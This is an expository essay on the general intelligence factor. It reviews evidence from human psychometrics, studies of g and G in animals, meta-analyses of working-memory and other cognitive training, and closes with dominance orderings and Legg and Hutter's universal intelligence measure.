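All the models so far explain why people differ, whereas the niche argument is about which mechanisms a human mind contains. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) traces this division to the psychologist Lee Cronbach, who in 1957 described two separate branches of scientific psychology, one that looks for mechanisms people share and one that measures how individuals vary.

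A mechanism that everyone has equally does not affect *g*, because a correlation depends only on how far each person is above or below the average. If a general learning mechanism added 50 points to everyone's score on each of four tests, removing those points would lower every score but leave the correlations unchanged. Separate modules can also vary together across people, as the heart and lungs can.

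During the twentieth century, people in many countries scored higher on intelligence tests than their parents had at the same age, a trend known as the Flynn effect. *To g or Not to g* (2026) found that gains among children aged 7 to 15 varied between subtests in ways that a single factor might not capture. The causes that raised a whole generation's scores may therefore differ from those that make one child score higher than another in the same class.

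Face recognition is a useful test case because many psychologists think people have a specialised mechanism for it. *The inter-association between face processing, intelligence, and autistic-like nonverbal communication* (2025) tested 253 people and found that general skill with faces had a loading of 0.49 on *g*, so the two shared about 24 per cent of their variation. This overlap is compatible with a specialised mechanism, which could vary with general health or depend partly on attention. Better evidence about the design of the mind comes from people who have severe difficulty recognising faces but otherwise normal abilities, because they show that one ability can fail by itself.

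*g* therefore neither refutes nor supports the idea that the mind is made of modules. The positive manifold does refute the separate claim that human abilities do not vary together.

### Gardner's multiple intelligences

The psychologist Howard Gardner came close to making that claim. In 1983 he proposed that people have several relatively independent intelligences, including linguistic and logical ones, which ordinary tests cover, and musical, bodily and interpersonal ones, which they mostly leave out. Holden and Tanenbaum (2023) write in *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* that the theory has little empirical support partly because it is hard to test. *The shared variance amongst the measures of individual differences and trait EI* (2026) also reports that researchers still dispute the theory for lack of evidence, whereas few now dispute *g*.

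In *Beyond g* (2006), Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon tried to test Gardner's theory directly by giving 200 adults two tests for each of the eight intelligences he proposed. The linguistic, logical, spatial, naturalistic and interpersonal tests loaded substantially on *g*, while the musical and bodily tests depended on it less. Gardner was probably right that conventional tests omit valuable abilities, and some of these may be fairly independent of the rest. But the abilities that most people would call intellectual are not independent of one another.

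### The case for a causal *g*

Defenders of *g* as a real cause can accept all the mathematics of the rival models, because a model that could produce the correlations is not necessarily the one that did. Thomson warned readers not to conclude that general ability was a fiction. Nobody has observed the elements in his model or measured all the links that mutualism needs. A single cause is simpler, and it readily explains why different test batteries agree so closely.

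Tredoux adds that vocabulary tests and Raven's matrices, in which people complete a pattern of abstract shapes, both load highly on the general factor even though they look entirely different. He suggests that someone with enough ability can turn many unlike problems into the same underlying problem, which would explain how people can do advanced mathematics that their ancestors never needed. He also objects that the steps of hard problems depend on one another, so a mind needs something to coordinate the work and cannot solve them just by applying more independent elements at once.

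This is a strong objection to Thomson's model, but a weaker one to process overlap theory, because that theory's executive processes could do the coordinating. The objection also draws a conclusion about how each mind works from how people differ. Every mind may need a general way of coordinating its parts, but people could be equally good at coordination and differ mainly in the parts. Successful prediction doesn't require a single cause either. A cost-of-living index can predict wage demands even though it combines many prices.

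Researchers have proposed several physical or mental causes for *g*, including mental speed, working memory and brain size, but have not agreed that any one of them fully explains it. Tredoux gives the correlation between brain size and intelligence as only about 0.4 in adults. A study described in a January 2026 EurekAlert release attributes *g* to how efficiently the brain's networks are organised and work together. That would help explain why diffuse brain injury affects so many abilities, but efficiency across a whole brain could itself be a summary of many separate properties. The best evidence for a causal *g* would be a single property whose change altered people's scores on every test in proportion to that test's loading on *g*.

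## Tests for general intelligence within and between animal species

Researchers have also looked for general factors in other animals. Within a species, they can test whether individuals that do well on one task also do well on others, which would give that species a *g* like the human one. They can also test whether species that do well on one kind of task do well on other kinds. Burkart and colleagues call the factor that summarises this pattern across species *G*.

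A general factor within a species (*g*) doesn't imply one across species (*G*), or vice versa. Suppose three species average 2, 5 and 8 on a memory test and have the same averages on a puzzle. Across species, the two tests correlate perfectly. But if animals with better memories are no better at the puzzle than others of their species, none of the three species has a *g*. Only *G* bears directly on whether species can be ranked.

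### Mice, monkeys and chimpanzees

The best evidence for *g* in animals comes from mice, which laboratories can test in large numbers. The psychologist Louis Matzel and his colleagues use five learning tasks. A mouse must learn which signal comes before a shock, how to avoid something unpleasant, how to get through a maze, which smell leads to food, and where to swim to get out of a pool. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) reports that the first factor in these experiments accounted for 38 to 43 per cent of the variation in scores.

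Matzel's team checked whether this factor reflected something other than learning by taking 21 other measurements of 43 mice, including running speed, balance and reactions to stress. General activity, physical ability and fear did not explain the factor. High-scoring mice did explore more, but drugs that reduced anxiety made mice explore more without improving their scores. Another experiment came closer to showing a cause than a correlation can. In it, training in working memory raised the mice's general scores, largely by improving their attention.

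A narrower ability could still explain much of the result, because several of the tasks involve navigation. When Charles Locurto and colleagues gave 60 mice a different set of problems in 2003, the first factor accounted for only 19 per cent of the variation, and they found no *g*. Their analysis included measures of activity and stress, which may have lowered the figure. Jayden van Horik and Stephen Lea suggest that animal batteries may mostly measure how fast an animal learns associations. A mouse that learns them quickly would do well on tasks involving smells, places or shocks. Van Horik and Lea recommend adding tests in which animals first learn a problem to the same standard and then apply the solution to something new.

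The evidence from primates is thinner. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues, 2009) reports a general factor, but no narrower ones, in 22 cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys, tested on 11 tasks. In a 1997 study of 30 rhesus macaques, one factor accounted for 48 per cent of the variation across six tasks. But the macaques ranged from young adults to very old animals, and their scores on that factor declined with age. If ageing makes monkeys worse at everything, a sample of mixed ages will show a general factor even if abilities are unrelated among monkeys of the same age.

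Two studies reached opposite conclusions about whether chimpanzees have a *g*. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2010) analysed the scores of 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children on 15 tasks and found no *g* in either group. The chimpanzees' scores formed two factors, one for spatial tasks and one for a mixture of physical and social tasks, and the children's scores formed three. William Hopkins and colleagues (2014) gave 99 chimpanzees 13 tasks from nearly the same battery and found a *g*. They estimated that genetic differences accounted for about half of the variation in it, and they got similar results when they retested 86 of the animals two years later.

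Differences in statistical method explain some of this conflict. Herrmann's team sorted the tasks into domains in advance, whereas Hopkins's team derived the factors from the scores. Researchers also often "rotate" factors so that each is strongly linked to a few tasks and is easier to interpret. A common form of rotation divides a general factor among several narrower ones, and in Hopkins's own data *g* seemed to disappear after this step. The children's results also give reason to doubt that Herrmann's analysis could have detected *g* in chimpanzees, although *g* may be harder to find in two-year-olds than in adults.

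### Birds and a fish

Flaim and Blaisdell tested 22 pigeons, aged from 1 to 18 years, on learning which pictures go together, adjusting when the rewarded choice changes, remembering a picture for a short time, and reacting quickly. When the analysis included all four tasks, the scores formed two components, and neither had positive loadings from every task. Without the reaction-time task, the remaining tasks all loaded positively on the first component. The researchers had reason to omit that task, because decision time in people is related to *g* more consistently than movement time is, and they could not separate the two in pigeons. Still, a general factor that appears only when one of four tasks is dropped is weak evidence of general intelligence.

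Adding a task had a similar effect in Western Australian magpies. An earlier study had found one component that accounted for 64.6 per cent of the variation across four non-social tasks. Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task*, gave the birds three non-social tasks and one social task, in which a magpie watched a person hide cheese in one of eight wells and then searched for it. Thirty-six birds completed all four tasks. The non-social tasks loaded on a first component, which accounted for 41 per cent of the variation, while the social task loaded mainly on a second. Because they used only one social task, the researchers could not tell whether it loaded separately because it was social.

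A high general score may not benefit the animal. Soravia, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, tested 38 southern pied babblers on two learning tasks and one self-control task. One factor accounted for 59.5 per cent of the variation, but the birds with lower scores produced more fledglings a year. The team suggests a trade-off between cognitive performance and breeding.

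Aellen and colleagues found no *g* in the cleaner wrasse, a reef fish that eats parasites off other fish. *Cleaner wrasse failed in early testing stages of both visual and spatial working memory paradigms* reports a follow-up. Because working memory and *g* go together in other species, the researchers expected the wrasse to have little working memory, and the fish did fail early in the tests. But wild wrasse often have to use what they have learned to choose between several options. They may be the kind of animal the niche argument predicts, one that makes complicated decisions without a general ability, though a single species cannot show how common such animals are.

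### Weak correlations and strong-looking factors

Many of these studies report that their first factor accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation, as in humans. The comparison is misleading, because the percentage depends on the number of tests. If *k* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the first component accounts for

[1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]/*k*

of the variation. Four completely unrelated tests would therefore give 25 per cent, and chance makes the figure higher in a small sample. For 15 tests, as in a typical human battery, 40 per cent requires an average correlation of about 0.36. For the five mouse tasks it requires only 0.25.

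In the magpie study, none of the six correlations between pairs of tasks was statistically significant. Blackburn's team shuffled the scores among the birds 10,000 times and repeated the analysis each time to test the role of chance. The tasks' average loading on the first component was 0.61 in the real data, just above the range of 0.01 to 0.58 that covered 95 per cent of the shuffled results.

Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, avoided the problem by combining the correlations themselves. The average across 555 pairs of measures was 0.185, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. They consider this relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals, and warn that misapplied factor methods can produce spurious results. By the formula above, five tests with an average correlation of 0.185 would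 give a first component that explains 35 per cent of the variance, which is close to the human figure.

The true correlations could be higher, however, because a single test is often a poor measure of an animal's ability. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems in common pheasants* reports mostly weak correlations even between very similar colour-learning tasks. If half of the variation in each test's scores were noise, a true correlation of 0.37 would appear as 0.185. Poirier's average is therefore compatible with either a weak *g* or a moderate one that researchers have measured badly. The average also combines many species, some of which may have a *g* while others do not.

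### Comparing species

The correlations are stronger across species. Burkart's team describes a 2006 analysis in which Robert Deaner, Carel van Schaik and Valen Johnson combined published experiments on 24 groups of primates, mostly genera. The experiments covered nine kinds of problem, including reaching around obstacles, using tools and reversal learning. A single factor correctly predicted 85 per cent of the rankings, and the great apes did better than all other primates. In a follow-up study, the factor correlated strongly with brain size.

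Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland (2011) used published reports of behaviour, rather than experiments, to compare 62 primate species on rates of innovation, learning from others, tool use, extracting hidden food and deceiving companions. One factor accounted for 65 per cent of the variation, which implies an average correlation of about 0.56 between the measures. The factor also correlated with brain size and with Deaner's factor. This agreement is impressive because experiments and field reports are prone to different errors, such as fear of the apparatus in experiments and uneven observation in the field. But a very varied sample makes a general factor look stronger, so twenty species of one genus would probably give a much lower percentage than a mixture of apes, monkeys and lemurs.

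Evan MacLean and colleagues (2014) tested self-control in 36 species. In one task, the animal had to reach food in a transparent cylinder through the open end instead of grabbing straight at it. In the other, it watched food move to a new hiding place and had to resist searching the old one. Among primates, species with larger brains showed more self-control. Burkart's team compared these scores with Deaner's factor for 11 kinds of primate and found that the two shared about two thirds of their variation.

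Researchers tend not to find *G* when they analyse the scores of individuals from several species together. In *A Modular Mind?*, Amici, Barney and colleagues (2012) did this for 99 apes and monkeys from seven species, tested on 17 tasks, and found neither *g* nor *G*. They also cite a comparison of long-tailed macaques and olive baboons in which species differences depended on the kind of task. Burkart's team replies that individual scores are noisier than species averages, and that specialised abilities can hide *G* among species with similar general abilities.

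In a commentary, Michael Woodley of Menie and colleagues claim to resolve the conflict. They compared chimpanzees with children and removed the tasks on which the children's scores hardly varied. Among the remaining tasks, the children's lead was larger on those that depended more on *g*. Burkart's team accepted this solution too readily. The correlation approached 1 only when three tasks were left, and three points can easily fall close to a line by chance.

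Some species also rank differently depending on the kind of task. Marmosets and tamarins do better than capuchins and squirrel monkeys on social tasks and worse on physical ones. Hyenas match the larger monkeys and apes in social skills, but nobody has found them unusually able in other ways.

### Primary and secondary modules

Burkart and colleagues conclude that many animals have general intelligence alongside specialised mechanisms. The evolved mechanisms, which they call *primary modules*, develop reliably in every member of a species, like a kitten's tendency to pounce on small moving objects. *Secondary modules* are skills that an animal learns with effort and practises until they become automatic. For example, chimpanzees from communities that use tools see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically similar chimpanzees from other communities do not.

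An adult's secondary module can look like a primary one, since both work quickly and without effort. Secondary modules can also hide *g*. If one clever chimpanzee has spent its youth cracking nuts and another fishing for termites, each may excel at its own skill and do poorly at the other's, so the two skills will not correlate. Burkart's team therefore prefers tests that depend little on experience. They also suggest having one group raise another group's young, because a skill that varies with the foster family cannot be a primary module. In one experiment, growing up in different company changed how readily young macaques made peace after fights, a trait researchers usually consider typical of a species.

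*G* is central to the case against a mind made only of primary modules. Burkart's team argues that if each species had evolved only the modules it needed, different species should excel at different things, and none should do well at everything.

*General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* (Shuker, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) objects that *G* is a summary of scores that gives very little information about the mechanisms behind them. It describes several other ways *G* could arise. Demands can occur together. For example, leaf-eating primates tend to have smaller groups, smaller ranges and less need to extract food or use tools, so completely separate modules for each demand would be correlated across species. Good depth vision and skilful hands could improve scores on many tasks. Observers of a large group also watch more animals at once, so they will record more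 innovation, deception and tool use.

Group size cannot explain Deaner's results in this way, because they come from experiments. Differences in eyes and hands could affect both experiments and field reports. Burkart's team replies that reversal learning, the task most closely tied to Deaner's factor, is less vulnerable because an animal has to master the first choice before the real test begins. That reply does not address the objection about niches, which is the most damaging because it explains *G* using only the specialised mechanisms that the niche argument proposes.

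In another commentary, Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch predict that most animal species will show a *g* whether or not they have general intelligence. Random mutations usually do harm, and one that affects several abilities will tend to worsen all of them. Animals with more such mutations would then score lower on everything, even if each ability had its own mechanism. These mutations could not produce *G*, but species differences in brain size or nerve-fibre insulation could, by raising or lowering many separate abilities together.

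In *Domains of generality*, Buskell and Halina criticise Burkart's team for using "general intelligence" to mean several different things. If it means flexibility, even bryozoans (tiny colonial animals known as sea-moss) have some. If it means forming ideas that are not tied to one response, far fewer animals qualify. These abilities also do not always vary together. In grackles and New Caledonian crows, flexible behaviour was unrelated to innovation, problem solving or brain size. Burkart's team accepts that a general factor needs checking against other evidence, but argues that selection could act on general ability even if it emerges from many separate processes.

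### How far species can be ranked

Most of these objections concern what causes *G*, but a rank order does not need a single cause. If great apes do better than other primates on nearly every test, they rank higher on those tests whether they have one general mechanism or many good specialized ones. The choice of tests is a more serious problem for the ranking because, as Arden and Zietsch point out, the abilities that make one species smart may not help another. Tool use and extracting food are easier for animals with hands, and none of Reader's five measures would capture a nutcracker's ability to remember thousands of caches.

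The psychologist Robert Sternberg would instead test animals on what they need in daily life, such as finding food, making shelter and avoiding predators. Burkart's team objects, much as Macphail did, that success at such tasks doesn't show whether an ability is general or specialised. Both criticisms are reasonable, but they favour opposite kinds of task. Familiar tasks reward each species' specialities, while unfamiliar ones may suit some species' bodies and senses better than others'.

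The evidence shows that some species can be ranked above others in intelligence. Among primates, abilities correlate strongly enough that most reasonable weightings of the tests would place great apes above lemurs. The order of marmosets and capuchins depends on how much weight social skills are given. No existing set of tests would be fair to both a chimpanzee and a nutcracker.

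## Whether training one mental skill improves others

Most research on general ability, in people and in other animals, relies on correlations, which cannot show whether improving one ability would improve another. Training experiments can test this. If people have a general ability that practice can raise, then practising one demanding skill should make them better at others that have little in common with it. Psychologists call improvement on tasks similar to the trained one *near transfer*, and improvement on tasks unlike it *far transfer*. For someone who practises memorising strings of digits, getting better at memorising strings of letters would be near transfer, and getting better at completing abstract patterns would be far transfer.

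### Identical elements

Teachers once defended subjects such as Latin partly by arguing that hard study strengthens the whole mind. In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901), the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested whether practice at one task improves performance even on similar tasks. In one experiment, people practised marking every word on a page that contained both *e* and *s*, and were tested before and after on marking other kinds of word. In another, people estimated the areas of rectangles of 10 to 100 square centimetres and learned the true area after each guess. They became more accurate, but all except one improved less at judging other shapes. Skill also varied between neighbouring sizes. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for areas of 41 and 3.1 for areas of 42, and in most of the data such differences were too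 common to be due to chance.

Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task helps with another only as far as the two share particular components, which they called *identical elements*. The exceptional participant had learned to allow for a constant error in the guesses, and that habit was just as useful with other shapes. The experiments were small and had no untrained comparison group. But people usually do better the second time they take a test, so without such a group, transfer would have looked larger than it was.

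The theory predicts that transfer will shrink as tasks become less alike. This makes it testable, although it can seem too easy to defend because almost any case of transfer can be attributed afterwards to some shared element. Sala and Gobet, in *Working memory training in typically developing children*, combined data on 2,375 children who had practised memory tasks or served as controls, and found the predicted pattern. The more a memory test resembled the training, the more the trained children gained on it.

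### The dual n-back experiments

For most of the twentieth century, psychologists had little success in raising intelligence by training. In 2008, Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported in *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* that practice on one memory task had improved people's reasoning about unfamiliar problems. They trained working memory because people who do well on working memory tests also tend to reason well.

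In their task, the *dual n-back*, a square appears somewhere on a screen for half a second while a voice reads out a letter. A new square and letter follow every three seconds. Each time, the person has to say whether the square is in the same place as it was *n* steps earlier, and whether the letter is the same. If *n* is 2 and the letters are K, R, K, the third letter is a match. The computer raises *n* when the person does well and lowers it when they struggle, so the task never becomes easy.

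*Single memory training task improves overall problem-solving intelligence* (Yong, 2008) describes how Jaeggi recruited 70 students and had half of them train for about half an hour a day, for 8, 12, 17 or 19 days. The others did no training. Both groups scored higher when they retook a pattern-completion test, but the trained students gained more, and those who had trained longest gained most. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* puts the effect at 7 per cent of the variation in scores on the second test. A few hours of practice on a cheap computer program had apparently improved problem-solving intelligence, which years of educational experiments had failed to do, and companies soon sold versions of the task.

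Redick, Shipstead and colleagues, in *No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training*, found serious problems with the experiment. It combined four small studies, each with a different length of training, with as few as seven people in a group. The students who trained for 8 days took a different intelligence test from the rest. Those who trained for 19 days had 20 minutes for their test, while those who trained for 12 or 17 days had 10 minutes for the same one. The apparent benefit of longer training could therefore have come from differences in the test or time limit. Two of the four studies showed no significant gain when analyzed separately.

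The untrained students were also a poor comparison, because people who have spent weeks on a hard mental exercise may expect to do better and try harder on the final test. To account for this, researchers use an *active control group*, whose members spend the same time on another demanding activity that should not train the ability in question. Jaeggi's team ran a larger study in 2010, but again compared the trained people with a group that was given nothing to do between the tests.

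Redick's team gave 24 young adults 20 sessions of dual n-back. Another 29 people spent 20 sessions searching for a letter F among similar shapes, and 20 did no training. Both training tasks became harder as people improved. Everyone took 17 tests of reasoning, working memory, multitasking, vocabulary, general knowledge and speed before, halfway through and after the training period.

If training raises general ability, the tests that depend most on *g* should improve most, and the researchers used enough tests to look for this pattern. In their data, one pattern-completion test had a loading of 0.71 on *g*, and a test of comparing numbers quickly had a loading of 0.16. If training raised *g* by half a standard deviation and did nothing else, scores should rise by about 0.36 of a standard deviation on the first test and 0.08 on the second.

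Both trained groups got better at their own task, but neither gained more than the untrained group on any of the 17 tests. Yet 10 of 23 people in the dual n-back group said that the study had changed how they went about their daily activities, compared with 5 of 49 in the other two groups. Three of the reasoning tests were too easy to leave much room for improvement, but excluding them did not change the result. The study was large enough to detect a gain of the size that Jaeggi had reported, though it could easily have missed a much smaller one.

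Other studies with active control groups got similar results. In *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence*, people who had completed 20 sessions of dual n-back were still better at the task six months later, but showed no improvement on reasoning, reading or even other tests of working memory. In *Dual N-Back Working Memory Training in Healthy Adults*, Lawlor-Savage and Goghari (2016) found no benefit after five weeks among 57 people aged 30 to 60.

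Dual n-back may be a poor way to train working memory, because scores on it correlate only weakly with scores on other working-memory tests. Harrison, Shipstead and colleagues, in *Working Memory Training May Increase Working Memory Capacity but Not Fluid Intelligence*, instead trained people on tasks that required remembering items while doing something else. The trainees got better at similar tasks with new materials, but their fluid intelligence did not improve.

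### Combining the studies

Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme combined 145 comparisons from 87 publications in *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence* (2016). Trained people gained about 0.3 of a standard deviation (one standard deviation is 15 points on an IQ test) on other working-memory tests, but less than 0.1 on tests of reasoning, reading and arithmetic.

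*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined meta-analyses covering children, adults and older people. Besides working-memory training, it included video games, music, chess and games that involve physical exercise. The researchers also tried to correct for *publication bias*, which arises because journals are more likely to publish positive results than failures. The table gives the average gain in standard deviations.

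| Comparisons included | Near transfer, working-memory training | Far transfer, working-memory training | Far transfer, all programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| All, corrected for publication bias | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Active control groups only | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Active control groups only, corrected | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

With both precautions in place, the studies still show near transfer but not far transfer. Far transfer varied between programmes and age groups no more than chance would produce, so there was no sign that one programme worked where the others failed. Sala and colleagues doubt that even the near transfer reflects better memory, because a real increase in working-memory capacity should have improved reasoning too. They think people probably just get better at a certain type of test.

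The estimate of exactly zero depends on some debatable choices. When the researchers' main check for publication bias found no evidence of a real effect, they generally used whichever estimate was closest to zero. But this hardly affects the conclusion, because the uncorrected average with active control groups is only 0.04, or 0.6 of an IQ point. Using active control groups could also make the benefit of training look smaller than it is, if the control activity improved general ability too. Any benefit missed this way would be small, though, because even the average that includes untrained control groups is less than two IQ points.

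Chess and music lessons follow the same pattern. Children who learned chess gained 0.13 across nine studies, but 0.05 across the three studies with active control groups. For music, the gain was 0.19 across 36 samples, but 0.03 across the 18 with active control groups. *Near and far transfer*, a reply to a later meta-analysis of music training by Sala and Gobet, objects that they left out near-transfer results for the music groups but not for the active control groups. It reanalyses their data and finds a significant benefit. If the objection is right, Sala and Gobet's comparison was unfair to music. But a result that mixes near and far transfer cannot show that music lessons improve general ability.

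Some researchers still find small gains from n-back training. A 2015 meta-analysis by Jacky Au and colleagues found a gain in fluid intelligence with an effect size of 0.24, but a reanalysis found that it disappeared in studies with active control groups. Melby-Lervåg's team did find a gain of 0.15 in such studies, but *Working memory training in healthy young adults* gives reasons to distrust it. The five largest effects behind the positive averages came from studies with fewer than 20 people per group and only one reasoning test. In four of those five, the control group's scores fell by more than the trained group's rose, and nobody has explained why a few weeks of another activity should make people worse at reasoning.

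According to the Psychonomic Society's *Working memory workout*, Anna Soveri and colleagues (2017) found that training on one n-back task greatly improved performance on other n-back tasks but produced only small gains on everything else. Fluid intelligence improved at least as much as performance on other kinds of working-memory test. If training had increased working-memory capacity, which then improved reasoning, those other memory tests should have improved more than reasoning did. It seems more likely that people learned how to do n-back tasks, perhaps with a slight boost from motivation.

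### Speed training and dementia

The most prominent recent claim for mental training comes from ACTIVE, a trial of older Americans. In 1998 and 1999, researchers recruited 2,802 people aged 65 or over and randomly assigned them to training in memory, reasoning or speed, or to no training. The speed group practised finding objects on a screen and dividing their attention, with the objects shown for shorter and shorter times. Each course had up to ten sessions over five or six weeks. The researchers then randomly chose some of those who had completed at least eight sessions to have booster sessions about one and three years later.

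Coe, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years*, matched 2,021 of these people to insurance records. Nearly half of the untrained group was diagnosed with dementia within 20 years. The rate of diagnosis was 25 per cent lower among people who had speed training with boosters, the figure NIH publicised in *Cognitive speed training over weeks may delay the diagnosis of dementia* (2026). Speed training without boosters made no difference.

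The result is encouraging but fragile. The three trained groups had similar reductions in the rate of diagnosis, at 15 per cent for memory, 13 for speed and 12 for reasoning, and none was statistically significant. Speed training stands out only when the researchers divide each group by whether its members had boosters. Their advance plan for the analysis did not mention boosters, which they attribute to an oversight, since boosters were part of the trial from the start. The fairest comparison is between people in the speed group who were randomly assigned to have boosters and those who were not, and it showed a reduction of 19 per cent, with borderline statistical significance. The control group had no contact with the trainers, so regular company and encouragement might have contributed to the result. One of the researchers also owns stock in the company that sells the speed training.

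Far transfer usually means better scores on untrained mental tasks, so a benefit measured by diagnoses wouldn't count, even if it is real. Training might have slowed the disease, or helped people cope well enough that they saw a doctor later. These effects would matter far more to most people than a few points on an IQ test, but they wouldn't require a rise in general ability. Earlier reports from the trial described gains in the particular ability each group had practised.

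### What schooling improves

School is a much longer course of training than any of these. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, combined 42 data sets with more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ by about one to five points. People who stay in education longer may have been cleverer to begin with, so they used only studies that tried to account for this. The estimated gain per year was about 1.2 points in studies that adjusted for an earlier test score, about 2.1 in studies of reforms that forced whole age groups to stay at school longer, and about 5.2 in studies that compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school. The last figure may be high partly because the children took the tests soon after the lessons.

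A gain in IQ scores from schooling could be far transfer, since schools do not usually teach IQ tests, or near transfer, since they do teach vocabulary, arithmetic and the habit of working through questions set by others. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found gains in every broad kind of ability they examined, which could come from an increase in *g* or from many separate cases of near transfer.

Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary had tried to tell these apart in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability, or in Specific Skills?* (2015). They studied 1,091 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at age 11 and took ten tests at about 70. After adjusting for the childhood score, a model in which schooling directly improved certain abilities fitted the data better than one in which it raised *g*. This is the most direct evidence on the question, but it comes from one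 generation in one region, and the participants were not randomly assigned to more or less schooling.

The comparison with school also shows how little a short training course can prove. Twenty sessions of dual n-back take 10 to 13 hours, while a school year has perhaps 900 hours of lessons. If general ability grew by five IQ points over a school year at a steady rate, 12 hours would add less than a tenth of a point, which no experiment could detect. Sala and colleagues use the same comparison to argue that if years of school have only a modest effect on general ability, a few weeks of games are unlikely to do more.

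Gains can also disappear. John Protzko (2015), in *The environment in raising early intelligence*, combined 39 randomised trials of programmes for young children. The programmes raised intelligence scores, but the advantage faded after they ended because the children who had taken part lost ground, not because the others caught up. One explanation is that such programmes teach the skills that the tests require without changing *g*. But Protzko (2016) examined a trial with 985 children of low birth weight and concluded that the programme had raised *g* by the age of three, although the gain had gone by five. If so, *g* can change in early childhood, but temporarily improving a child's surroundings may not be enough to keep it high. The benefits of ordinary schooling seem to last much longer, since Ritchie and Tucker-Drob still found them in old age.

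### Why failed transfer does not rule out a general ability

Far transfer can occur only if people have a general ability, practice can raise it, and the training exercises it enough to make a measurable difference. When transfer fails, at least one of these conditions has not been met, but we can't tell which from the failure alone. The training studies therefore don't show that people have only a collection of separate skills and no general ability.

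In training experiments, a general mental capacity that stays fixed in adults would produce the same results as no general capacity at all. Height, for example, helps with basketball, picking fruit and seeing over a crowd, but practising one of these does not make an adult taller or any better at the others. Training experiments on these activities would find no far transfer, even though height helps with all three. Sala and colleagues, among the firmest sceptics about far transfer, accept that general ability exists. They argue that it helps some people excel in several fields by letting them learn each subject faster, without carrying skills from one to another.

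Identical elements do not imply separate mental devices either. Thorndike and Woodworth described the mind as "a machine for making particular reactions to particular situations", but they thought that practice worked by forming associations. A single, general process of association could teach a person to judge rectangles, spell and play chess, even if each lesson helped only with its own subject. They also pointed out that they had measured how well people performed a second task, not how quickly they could improve at it. Most later researchers have likewise tested performance straight after training, so they could have missed it if training made people faster at learning new subjects.

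Some failures to transfer may result more from the training than from how the mind works. *Is the Link from Working Memory to Analogy Causal?* notes that transfer can fail because the training did not improve working memory, because working memory has little to do with the ability tested, or because the tests do not measure what the researchers intended. The human results also may not hold for every mind, since Louis Matzel's team raised the general learning scores of mice by training their working memory.

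One way to test whether people have a fixed general capacity or none is to have them do two unrelated tasks at once, such as judging shapes while following an argument. If both tasks draw on one limited capacity, people should do worse at each, and the interference should grow as either task gets harder, even when the tasks use different senses and responses. Tasks that use separate mechanisms should not interfere. People seem to catch cheats in the Wason card task just as well while doing a second task, which suggests that catching cheats makes little use of any shared capacity. Many other pairs of tasks do interfere, but the cause may be a narrower bottleneck, such as having to choose two responses at the same moment.

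Researchers could also change the brain without practice, for example with a drug or by treating a dietary deficiency. If the treatment acted on a general capacity, the gains should follow the pattern that Redick's team looked for after training. If there were only separate mechanisms, a treatment that acted on one of them should improve only a few related tests. Broad gains that tracked *g*, after a treatment with a narrow and well-understood effect on the brain, would be good evidence that a general capacity exists and that practice is the wrong way to raise it.

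## Whether one number can rank different minds

Even if every person has a general capacity, it would not provide a scale for comparing a person with a bird such as the nutcracker, or with a machine. There are no agreed weights for different abilities, but an invented example with three tasks shows that this is a problem for only some pairs of minds.

| Mind | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Total with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 |
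|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 5 | 6.8 | 4.0 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 5 | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| C | 9 | 9 | 6 | 8.4 | 8.4 |

A beats B whenever the first weight is more than 1.2 times the second. But C beats both with any positive weights, because C does at least as well as each of them on every task and better on at least one. This relation is called *dominance*. Someone can deny that any total is correct and still say that C is the most able of the three.

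Dominance also depends only on the order of the scores on each task, not on the gaps between them. With equal weights, B beats A by 17 points to 16. If the examiners rescored the first task so that a 9 became a 12 and a 4 stayed the same, A would win by 19 to 17, although nobody had performed differently. C would still lead, because the rescoring wouldn't change who did better on each task.

But C does not dominate A if A beats C on even one task, and a longer list of tasks is more likely to include such a task. For example, nutcrackers are better than people at finding thousands of buried seeds, so people do not dominate nutcrackers if the list includes that task.

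### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to derive the weights from a principle. After comparing psychologists' definitions, they concluded that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent can be a person, an animal or a program. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, the agent repeatedly guesses how many heads will come up on two coins. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one head, but if they are biased, a good learner would notice and change its guess.

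They define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, which is never more than 1. *K*(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million.

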